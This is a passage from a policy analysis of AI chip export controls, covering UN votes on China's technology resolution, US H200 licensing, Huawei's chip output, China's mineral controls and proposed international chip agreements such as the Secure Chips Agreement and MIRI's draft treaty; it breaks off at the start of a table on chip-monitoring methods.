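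It is not clear whether support grew again in 2026. The First Committee approved the new version on 30 October, New York time. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that the text had broad international support. She said it still urges governments to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. The plenary adopted it on 3 December (4 December in Beijing). *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026) reports that another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, then said it had passed by a high vote, but neither spokesperson gave a number.

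The missing figures would be useful because the United States issued its rule on data centres abroad between the October and December votes. If some governments changed sides, the rule would be one possible reason.

Guo linked the resolution to AI much more directly than the 2024 text does. Wan and Cao report that he said AI and other new technologies were widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and that abusing export controls to build a technological "iron curtain" was unpopular. This is China's interpretation of the vote. Governments that supported the resolution agreed to its text but may not share his view of American policy.

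### How the votes divide

In 2024 the United States, Britain and India requested votes on all or parts of the text, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The First Committee voted separately on two paragraphs, keeping the one on undue restrictions by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions, and the one on guiding principles by 94 to 53, with 17 abstentions. It then approved the whole text by 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions. The plenary results a month later were similar, at 92 to 54 on restrictions and 96 to 54 on guiding principles.

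The committee's roll call shows where individual governments stood.

| Government | Undue restrictions | Guiding principles | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | Abstained |
| Mexico, Chile, Philippines | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Brazil, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
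| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China, Russia, South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The coalition and every member of the European Union voted the same way. The Dutch government has fought Washington over who decides on ASML's exports, but it still did not support China's text. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, has no seat in the Assembly.

The votes closely tracked membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Of its 42 members, 38 voted against the whole text. Russia, one of the resolution's sponsors, and South Africa voted for it, while India and Mexico abstained. The overall pattern makes sense because the resolution criticises groups like Wassenaar, and governments outside such groups have no say in the groups' control lists. The other 15 votes against came mostly from small European states and from Pacific islands with close ties to the United States.

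India once complained that suppliers' groups kept technology from it, but in 2024 it voted to delete a similar complaint from a General Assembly resolution. By then it belonged to every such group except the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China was blocking its membership. India probably had little interest in weakening groups it had worked hard to join, or in helping China present itself as the defender of open access. But it did not vote against the resolution as a whole, which suggests that it still holds some of its old grievance.

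Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported the resolution without endorsing its sharpest paragraph. Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, so the paragraph partly criticized its own practice. The Emirates' desire for American AI chips in 2024 is a less convincing explanation for its abstention, because Saudi Arabia wanted them too and voted yes on everything.

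The restrictions paragraph received 87 votes and the whole text 102, a gap that comes mostly from absences rather than doubt among China's supporters. Sixteen governments voted for the whole text but not for the paragraph. Eleven of them, including Kenya and Vietnam, did not vote on the paragraph at all. Only Brazil, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Myanmar and Iran abstained on it. Iran has been under sanctions for decades, so it is very unlikely to have thought the wording too harsh. It may have disliked the implication that some unilateral coercive measures are legal.

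In November 2026, the United States placed five countries under its new licensing rule. All five had voted for the whole text two years earlier. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had also supported the restrictions paragraph, while Brazil and Singapore had abstained on it. The votes predate the rule, so they were not a reaction to it, but governments with this record are unlikely to welcome a request to endorse the rule.

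### The arguments on each side

New Zealand makes no advanced chips or lithography machines, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain its objection. Christine Nam, an adviser in its delegation, explained the vote in a statement that the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade published as *United Nations General Assembly*. She said her government strongly supported international cooperation for development, but not initiatives that would undermine efforts to stop the spread of weapons and sensitive technologies. It still considered the resolution such an initiative, despite changes that year.

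The resolution's first operative paragraph applies "without prejudice" to governments' non-proliferation obligations, but most export controls on dual-use goods are not legal obligations. Wassenaar's members follow its lists by political agreement, and the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools go beyond those lists. A government could therefore meet all its NPT commitments and still have its controls called undue. If "guiding principles" later set out when refusing an export was acceptable, exporters would face a second standard, written by an Assembly in which buyers far outnumber sellers.

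The Western argument treats any criticism of export controls as a threat to non-proliferation. It is weaker as a defence of the chip controls, because a government could object to protecting the American lead over China without wanting weapons to spread. The coalition uses the argument to avoid defending that lead.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China wants a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" order for non-proliferation and export control. The phrase implies that some export controls would remain, but leaves open whether a supplier could refuse a buyer it distrusted, which is the main question for chips. China does not apply the principle consistently. It has restricted exports of critical minerals to Japan and the United States. The resolution covers exports to all member states, so Japan could cite the same paragraph against China.

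Reaching Critical Will also lists Indonesia, Colombia and Iran among the governments that explained their votes, and Pakistan and Cuba among those that made general statements. Some of the governments that publicly support the resolution therefore have their own disputes with the suppliers.

### What a yes vote means

China had 34 co-sponsors for its 2024 resolution, including Palestine, which has no vote. Twenty were African states. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and all the Gulf states did not co-sponsor it. About two-thirds of the governments that voted for the resolution in committee had not sponsored it.

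Many of them had reason to vote yes because the preamble is largely about development, scientific exchange and help for poorer countries. A health ministry that has waited a year for an export licence on laboratory equipment, for example, has a complaint unrelated to AI chips. For a government in that position, supporting the resolution had little downside, while opposing it would have meant voting against language that developing countries have used at the UN for decades.

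The 53 opponents do not generally object to that language. On the same day in December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the relationship between disarmament and development without a vote, apart from a separate vote on one paragraph. The disagreement over China's text must therefore be mainly about export controls.

The number of votes is another reason for caution. In two meetings that day, the Assembly adopted 72 texts in nearly 200 recorded votes, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Few governments can have thought seriously about every one. According to the committee's report on China's text, Madagascar abstained on the whole resolution but had meant to vote for it, and Côte d'Ivoire voted for the restrictions paragraph but had meant to abstain.

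The votes are better evidence that many governments are willing to complain publicly about suppliers' restrictions, so the coalition cannot claim that the rest of the world silently accepts its controls. In all three votes with known totals, supporters of China's text clearly outnumbered its opponents. They made up more than half of the UN's members only in 2024, and even then the paragraph on undue restrictions received 92 votes, just short of half.

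### Could the Assembly endorse the coalition's controls?

A rough count based on the 2024 committee roll call suggests that the United States and its partners would lose if they asked the Assembly to approve their chip controls on China. Even on the generous assumption that they won all 53 governments that opposed China's text, all 25 that abstained, and the 5 that supported the text but abstained on its restrictions paragraph, they would lose by 83 votes to 97. They would need eight more governments to change sides to win.

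China could also ask for a higher threshold. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, recommendations on maintaining international peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members voting yes or no. The Assembly evidently did not apply that rule to China's resolution, which passed in 2021 with about 60 per cent. In 2024 the resolution received 105 of 158 votes, one short of two-thirds. If the Assembly applied the rule to the coalition's text, 37 governments would have to change sides instead of eight.

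These sums assume that every government that voted for China's resolution would vote against the coalition's, but many would abstain. The United States could also offer chips, investment or tariff relief in return for support. Those offers would probably work best on governments that want to build data centres, such as the Emirates. But the coalition would be asking countries to approve controls in which they have no say, soon after the United States extended some of those controls to five of those countries.

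Amendments would be another risk, because any member can propose changes to a draft. In 2024 the First Committee considered two proposed amendments to an American-led text on weapons of mass destruction in space. China could try to insert its paragraph on undue restrictions into the coalition's resolution, and it would have a good chance, since it won the vote on that paragraph by 92 to 54 in the 2024 plenary. If it succeeded, the sponsors would have to withdraw their own text or vote against it.

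A more general resolution would win much more support. In 2024 the Assembly supported the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation by 172 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. A group of states drew up this voluntary code outside the UN, much as the coalition drew up its controls. But every state that subscribes to the code accepts the same restraint, and the code names no state as a target. That year the Assembly also passed a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, so AI does not by itself divide the Assembly.

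The coalition could probably win a similar majority for a text urging governments to keep AI chips away from terrorists and secret weapons programmes. China might well vote for it, as it did for Resolution 1540. Such a text would support inspections and action against smuggling, but not a countrywide control on sales to China. If the sponsors added one, they would again face the count of 83 against 97.

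The coalition's members have reasons not to seek a General Assembly resolution against China. The Dutch and Japanese governments have taken care not to name China in their rules, and sponsoring such a resolution would single it out in front of 193 governments. Even if it passed, the resolution would be a recommendation that China could ignore, and every government would still decide its own export licences.

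## Do chip sales, Chinese production and counter-controls make a common rule more likely?

A General Assembly vote would not bind China, so a common rule on chips depends mainly on what the United States and China would accept from each other. Since late 2025 the United States has licensed some sales of fairly advanced AI chips to China, and China has shown that it can withhold minerals that Western factories need. Chinese chipmakers are also trying to make access to American chips less valuable, though they are still far from succeeding.

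### How an H200 gets to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received 25 per cent, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Five weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into a rule. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, about 15,800, but more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the processing limit.

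TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and the Bureau still presumes it will deny licences for shipments to China from anywhere else. The chips must therefore enter the United States first. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive, and an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the policy requires this route.

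The exporter must also certify that:

- its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the sale will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- no military user will get the chips, and the buyer will screen anyone who rents time on them.

Chinese-owned data centres outside China remain under a presumption of denial.

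In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so the cap would allow about 1 million to China. McGuire calculated that this would raise the AI computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 per cent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. That now looks too high, because a later estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. A million H200s would add about 114 per cent to Huawei's output, and a smaller percentage to China's total output.

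### Approved, but mostly not delivered

Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. These figures come from licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about as much computing power as everything Huawei makes this year.

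The Bureau seems to have been keen to approve them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, pressed his staff to work faster. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the US Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after they got their licences.

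Few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centres. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. By then the main obstacle was probably Beijing's own case-by-case licensing of H200 imports.

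Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even though they are short of computing power. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licences allow each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside mainland China. A Chinese company would struggle to put them in Malaysia, because the US rule presumes denial of licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Putting them in Hong Kong meets both governments' rules, because US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020 and Beijing does not count it as part of the mainland.

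About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and 600,000 H200s would be worth several times that at any plausible price. So either most of the stored chips still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or one of the figures is wrong. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

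### Does selling the chips undercut the case for refusing them?

The sales show that Washington will negotiate over at least some of the exports it has refused. The policy change followed a Trump-Xi summit in South Korea in late 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia. Minerals had played a part in an earlier decision to let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said those sales were necessary to get China to restart shipments of key materials.

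Chip sales to China also make it harder to argue that the controls mainly guard against a military danger. The volume cap allows China half as many H200s as American customers buy, so if they buy 2 million, China may have 1 million. But supplying a Chinese weapons laboratory is no less dangerous when Americans buy more chips. The cap makes sense only as a way to keep China behind, and the Bureau says fairly openly that its conditions should stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

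The conditions that do concern danger are weaker. The laboratory test measures how powerful a chip is but can't show how it will later be used. The Bureau relies largely on certificates for that, and McGuire doubts it could ever prove that a certificate was knowingly false. He calls the policy incoherent because applying the conditions strictly would block nearly all sales, while applying them loosely would not address the risks the rule describes.

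In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, Kessler defends controlled sales of the H200 by saying they will strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". A government can reasonably accept some danger in return for a benefit, as nuclear suppliers do when they sell reactors. But the Dutch government could make the same argument for selling ASML's older machines. Chatham House criticises Washington's policy as "inconsistent and mercurial" and says the policy changes disrupt industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

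Beijing has also accepted far fewer American chips than Chinese companies ordered, which weakens the idea that supply alone could secure China's consent to a common rule. But Washington can stop issuing the present licences at any time, and if Beijing expects another cutoff, it has good reason not to let its companies build their data centres around Nvidia. A guaranteed supply might therefore be worth more to Beijing than the licences are.

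### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC now manufactures most of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

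| Output in H100-equivalents | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, Huawei using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million |
| 2030, optimistic case for Huawei | 12 to 18 million | no estimate |

Huawei's output hardly grows between 2026 and 2028 in this projection because much of this year's production depends on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. Making more chips with the slower memory, or smuggling more, would raise the 2028 figure. But even a very large smuggling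 operation would bring Huawei to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, then used the count to estimate how much power the buildings could use and how many chips Huawei had probably installed. Horinger is among China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have about seven times Horinger's computing power.

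These comparisons cover only processing speed. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters a lot for running a finished model. If its best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets the same bandwidth per dollar from either chip. Huawei can also link thousands of chips into one system. But Huawei's software remains a weakness, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's chips.

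### The part that still comes from abroad

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes its best chips with DUV machines and multiple patterning. Its leading process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030, because China's advanced lithography machines will probably not be ready before then.

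China's December 2025 rule requires chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment domestically, but in the short run it does little to reduce the country's dependence on imported lithography machines. Suppose a factory spends $4 billion on tools, including $1 billion on lithography. It could meet the quota with $2 billion of Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and depositing layers, and still import every lithography machine. The American and Japanese makers of those other tools would lose sales well before ASML did. China would then depend on fewer foreign suppliers, and the Netherlands, whose government has objected most to American pressure, would hold more of the coalition's remaining leverage and be even harder to replace.

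A quota also gives Chinese toolmakers steady customers who report faults and pay for improvements. The quota will probably raise costs and reduce the share of working chips for a while, but Beijing evidently considers protection against another round of controls worth those drawbacks.

### When would a second supplier matter?

The coalition can attach conditions to its chips because buyers have almost no other suppliers. If a country wants 100,000 H100-equivalents for its hospitals, banks and universities, and refusing American conditions means getting none, it will accept a good deal of inspection. If Huawei would sell it 70,000, it would lose only the other 30,000 by refusing, so it could bargain for better terms or turn the conditions down.

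For now, Huawei has few AI chips to export. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei could hardly supply large foreign markets before about 2030. Even in the optimistic case, its output that year would be 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected 2028 output.

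But Huawei can help one country without matching Nvidia. The 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example are only about 11 per cent of Huawei's output this year, and Beijing could decide to divert that many from Chinese customers to a government it wanted to befriend. So the coalition could lose its leverage over a few small buyers years before it loses leverage over India or the Gulf states, which want far more chips. This would hurt a universal regime more than it hurts the present controls, because a universal regime needs the small states as members.

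American sales to China could even speed this up. McGuire notes that Chinese firms with H200s at home would need fewer Huawei chips there and could use Huawei's chips in data centres abroad, where the American rule stops them from using Nvidia's. Refusing all sales also has a drawback, since it gives Huawei the whole Chinese market. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, so for several years sales on that scale would add more computing power than China lost through any delay they caused to Huawei.

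### China's own export controls

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in small amounts in magnets, lasers and electronics. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

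In October 2025 China added five more metals to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. China had complained for years about similar American "long-arm jurisdiction", but it has barely used its own. After the summit in South Korea it suspended the October measures for a year, while the April licensing continued. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

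China has treated gallium, germanium and antimony similarly. It generally banned their sale to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users has stayed in force.

| | United States | China |
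|---|---|---|
| Goods it can withhold | AI chips and some chipmaking tools | Rare earths, gallium and related materials |
| Authority over foreign-made goods | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Recent relief | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers suspended |
| Recent tightening | November 2026 rule on data centres abroad | Regulations of April 2026 |

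Mineral controls are better suited than chip controls to forcing a quick concession. A factory that runs out of magnets may stop within weeks, whereas a laboratory without new chips keeps working on its old ones and falls behind gradually. But mineral controls are probably also easier to escape in the long run, since other countries have rare-earth deposits and can build refineries if they are willing to pay for them, while nobody outside the Netherlands can yet build the EUV machines used to make advanced chips.

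### When a company cannot obey both governments

Two sets of export controls do not by themselves make it impossible for a company to obey both governments. A Dutch lithography machine might contain American chips and magnets made with Chinese dysprosium. If China's October 2025 rules came back into force, the maker might need permission from Washington, Beijing and The Hague to sell it. Getting all three permissions would be slow and expensive, but the company could still obey all three governments by not exporting the machine.

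A company cannot obey both governments if one forbids a sale and the other forbids the company to refuse it. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibited organisations from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies and allowed those companies to sue. In April 2026, new Chinese regulations on supply-chain security and on foreign laws that reach beyond their own territory gave officials broader powers to respond.

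Suppose SMIC asks a foreign toolmaker's Shanghai office to repair a machine, and American rules forbid the repair. If the office refuses because of those rules, SMIC may sue it in a Chinese court. If it sends an engineer, the United States may fine the company or cut off its American parts. The toolmaker could ask Washington for a licence or Beijing for an exemption, or it could blame a shortage of engineers and hope to avoid further questions. A company that depends heavily on American technology would probably still obey the American rules and risk punishment by China.

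Beijing has reason to enforce its counter-controls sparingly, because ruinous penalties might drive out foreign companies whose machines China still needs. But the threat of penalties can influence companies and their governments even if few cases reach court. It also makes joining the coalition less attractive, because a new member's companies would have to choose between obeying its export controls and avoiding Chinese penalties.

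### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan for $30 billion of tariff cuts, a promise to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), none of which was an agreement on chips.

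The Shenzhen summit left chip controls unresolved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety and a conversation about superintelligence, which Trump did not define. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology or rare earths. The two governments appear willing to discuss the dangers of AI as long as they keep chip supply out of the talks. This makes talks easier, but it also means neither side has offered to exchange safety measures for chips.

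Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued its rule on data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). A week later, the ministry still extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and the other metals.

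Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China badly wants to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". She says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing blame the latest American rule on divisions inside the administration and see Trump himself as their best hope. If those officials are right, a promise from Trump is less reliable than it seems, because other American officials can undermine it and Congress is moving its own restrictions through the defence bill. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

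### Restraint, or two rival systems?

On a hopeful reading, the United States and China will both hold back because each can now hurt the other, and this habit may grow into a common rule. The past year gives this some support. China suspended its October controls, the United States delayed the ownership rule that had helped set off the Nexperia dispute, and Beijing did not retaliate immediately in November. A supplier country that fears retaliation also has a selfish reason to want limits on all export controls, including its own.

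So far, though, the restraint covers mainly the newest measures. The American chip controls of 2022 and the Chinese licensing of April 2025 both remain. China has also begun to renew its suspensions for two months at a time instead of a year, so they could lapse sooner. The two governments also disagree on what would break the truce. Beijing considered the November rule a breach of the leaders' understanding, while Washington issued it just before a friendly summit. Without an agreed text, each can sincerely accuse the other of cheating.

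The less hopeful reading, that China and the United States are building separate systems, fits their longer-term behaviour better. China limits imports of the H200 and makes its factories buy Chinese tools. The United States organises supply chains with friendly countries through Pax Silica. As each side depends less on the other, it has less to fear from retaliation and less reason to hold back. Restraint may therefore be strongest now, while China still needs foreign lithography and American companies still need Chinese minerals.

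That would be an argument for negotiating soon, but each government can find reasons to wait. Chinese officials can expect Chinese-made chips and tools to improve their position in the 2030s. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei grows from about 26 times this year to about 100 times in 2028, so American officials can conclude that China will need American chips more than ever. Both could be right, because their expectations cover different periods.

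A truce between the United States and China would also leave out other countries. China's suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony applied only to buyers in the United States. A data centre in Malaysia may need US approval for its Nvidia chips, and a motor factory there needs Chinese approval for its dysprosium. Governments in Malaysia's position would gain from a rule that limited both powers, but the H200 sales and the mineral suspensions have not brought them into the bargaining.

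## What kind of chip agreement could China join?

The H200 licences and the pauses in China's mineral controls are temporary, and either government can end them on its own. Several researchers have proposed more lasting agreements, in which countries would get AI chips in return for accepting inspections or limits, but no government has adopted one.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify countries. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would start with the United States and its allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would tie chip exports to certification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably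 kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, calls for the United States and China to halt the most advanced AI development together.

| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts duties | Countries that want a certificate | The United States and allies at first | Chip suppliers, then importers | The United States and China, then others |
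| What China receives | An end to penalties on uncertified countries | Nothing unless members admit it | Advanced chips, once certified | A veto, and chips for approved uses |
| What the United States gives up | Setting the standards alone | Some of the benefits of its AI | The power to refuse a China that passes | Its lead, and all large training runs |
| How members check | Audits of national regulation | Each member regulates its own developers | Registry and audits, later hardware | Inspectors in every large data centre |

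### Certifying countries instead of naming them

Trager's organisation would certify countries that regulate their AI developers properly, and would leave the companies to national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits national aviation authorities. Members could then ban imports of products made with AI in uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

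A certificate would give excluded countries something to work towards, which the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 list did not. An agency with published standards could tell each country which standards it had failed to meet.

The standards could still single out China without naming it, for example by requiring that no army have legal access to a country's commercial data centres. Trager and colleagues also limit their design to civilian AI. The United States officially justifies restricting chip sales to China largely on military grounds, so it could accept China's certificate and still refuse to sell it chips.

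Under O'Keefe's proposal, whose title recalls the Atoms for Peace programme, members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. A country like Malaysia might get more from this than from the present controls, but China would face a better organised coalition.

American policy has since moved away from certification by exempting American owners in the November 2026 rule. Singapore's talks with Washington about trusted access may bring back some of the idea.

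### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan needs two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for advanced AI and monitor them. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. To comply, a country would have to regulate its largest training runs, roughly those above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its developers might have to assess the risks before training, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them.

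Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Manufacturers give every advanced chip an identity number, and companies report each transfer to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin.
2. Each holder answers for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chipmakers add features that can confirm a chip's location, limit its connections to other chips or shut it down.
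4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

The first three phases mainly improve enforcement of the existing controls. The United States could complete them and stop, and China would see years of tighter enforcement before anyone offered it a certificate. The registry would also have to include Huawei and SMIC before it could cover Chinese-made chips.

Belfield does not expect China to be a founding member of the agency. He would build it from a network of government AI safety institutes, mostly in the United States and allied countries, and from the international AI summits, which China has attended. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. By the time China applied, others would have written the standards and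 would be judging its application. China was in a similar position when it applied to three of the export-control groups, and those applications stalled.

He anticipates the charge that his agreement would divide the world as unfairly as the NPT does, and expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. On China, he answers that the controls already cut it off from advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That was a good answer when he wrote it in September 2024, but it is weaker now that Washington licenses some H200 sales, because China would be comparing the certificate with an unreliable supply instead of none. It also assumes that an allied agency would certify China if China met the standards.

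Belfield's wider plan may make Beijing doubt that. He also proposes that the United States, its allies and their leading companies train the most advanced models together, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. China might therefore qualify for chips while the coalition pooled its own to stay ahead, which would reassure American officials who care about the lead.

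### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council. The council would adopt amendments by consensus, so each country could block them. Other countries could only recommend amendments. MIRI's researchers chose this arrangement because two governments can change a rule faster than two hundred governments can.

The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility with inspectors, but could still run existing models there.

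Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Chipmaking tools would face a stricter rule, because a chip is useful for a few years but a factory can keep making chips for much longer. Every transfer of tools, even between members, would need the council's consensus, so the United States could veto an ASML sale to SMIC and China could veto one to Intel. The Dutch government already objects to sharing its licensing decisions with the United States, and it would have to share them with China too. But MIRI's researchers suggest that the council might later admit countries with special leverage over AI, which could help the Netherlands.

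The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and better ways to make them. That would hold back Nvidia, but it would also stop Huawei from catching up. China would accept the same limit on its models as the United States, though its chip factories would still be worse. That would matter less than it does today, because neither country could use its factories to support ever larger training runs.

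*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text from If Anyone Builds It, spreads power more widely. Published alongside a book by two of MIRI's leaders, it gives every member one vote in an annual conference. Its 15-seat council reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and decides most questions by majority. If all the members voted, eight votes would normally be enough, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have a veto. Smaller countries would probably prefer this version. The United States would have good reason to prefer the other text, because it has lost four General Assembly votes on export restrictions since 2021.

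MIRI's researchers admit that governments lack the political will for their agreement, but MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presents it as one example of what states could sign. Whether governments would sign depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. A president who feared human extinction might readily give up the American lead, but one who did not would see little reason to shut down the country's most successful industry.

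Chinese membership would solve the problem of countries that stay outside the agreement, which the other designs leave open. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that if China, the United States and its close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically make the best AI hardware. Outsiders would also lose access to members' markets for AI services, while members could use the coalition's computers. Small countries might still hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to the size of their economies, so MIRI wants richer members to help pay.

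### Checking use instead of refusing supply

If a supplier could see where its chips were and how they were being used, it could sell them to a country it distrusted and object only to particular uses. Ansari rates twenty methods for monitoring chips in this way on a four-point scale. The ratings are one author's judgement and are based on published research, so secret work may be further along.

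| Method | What it would establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
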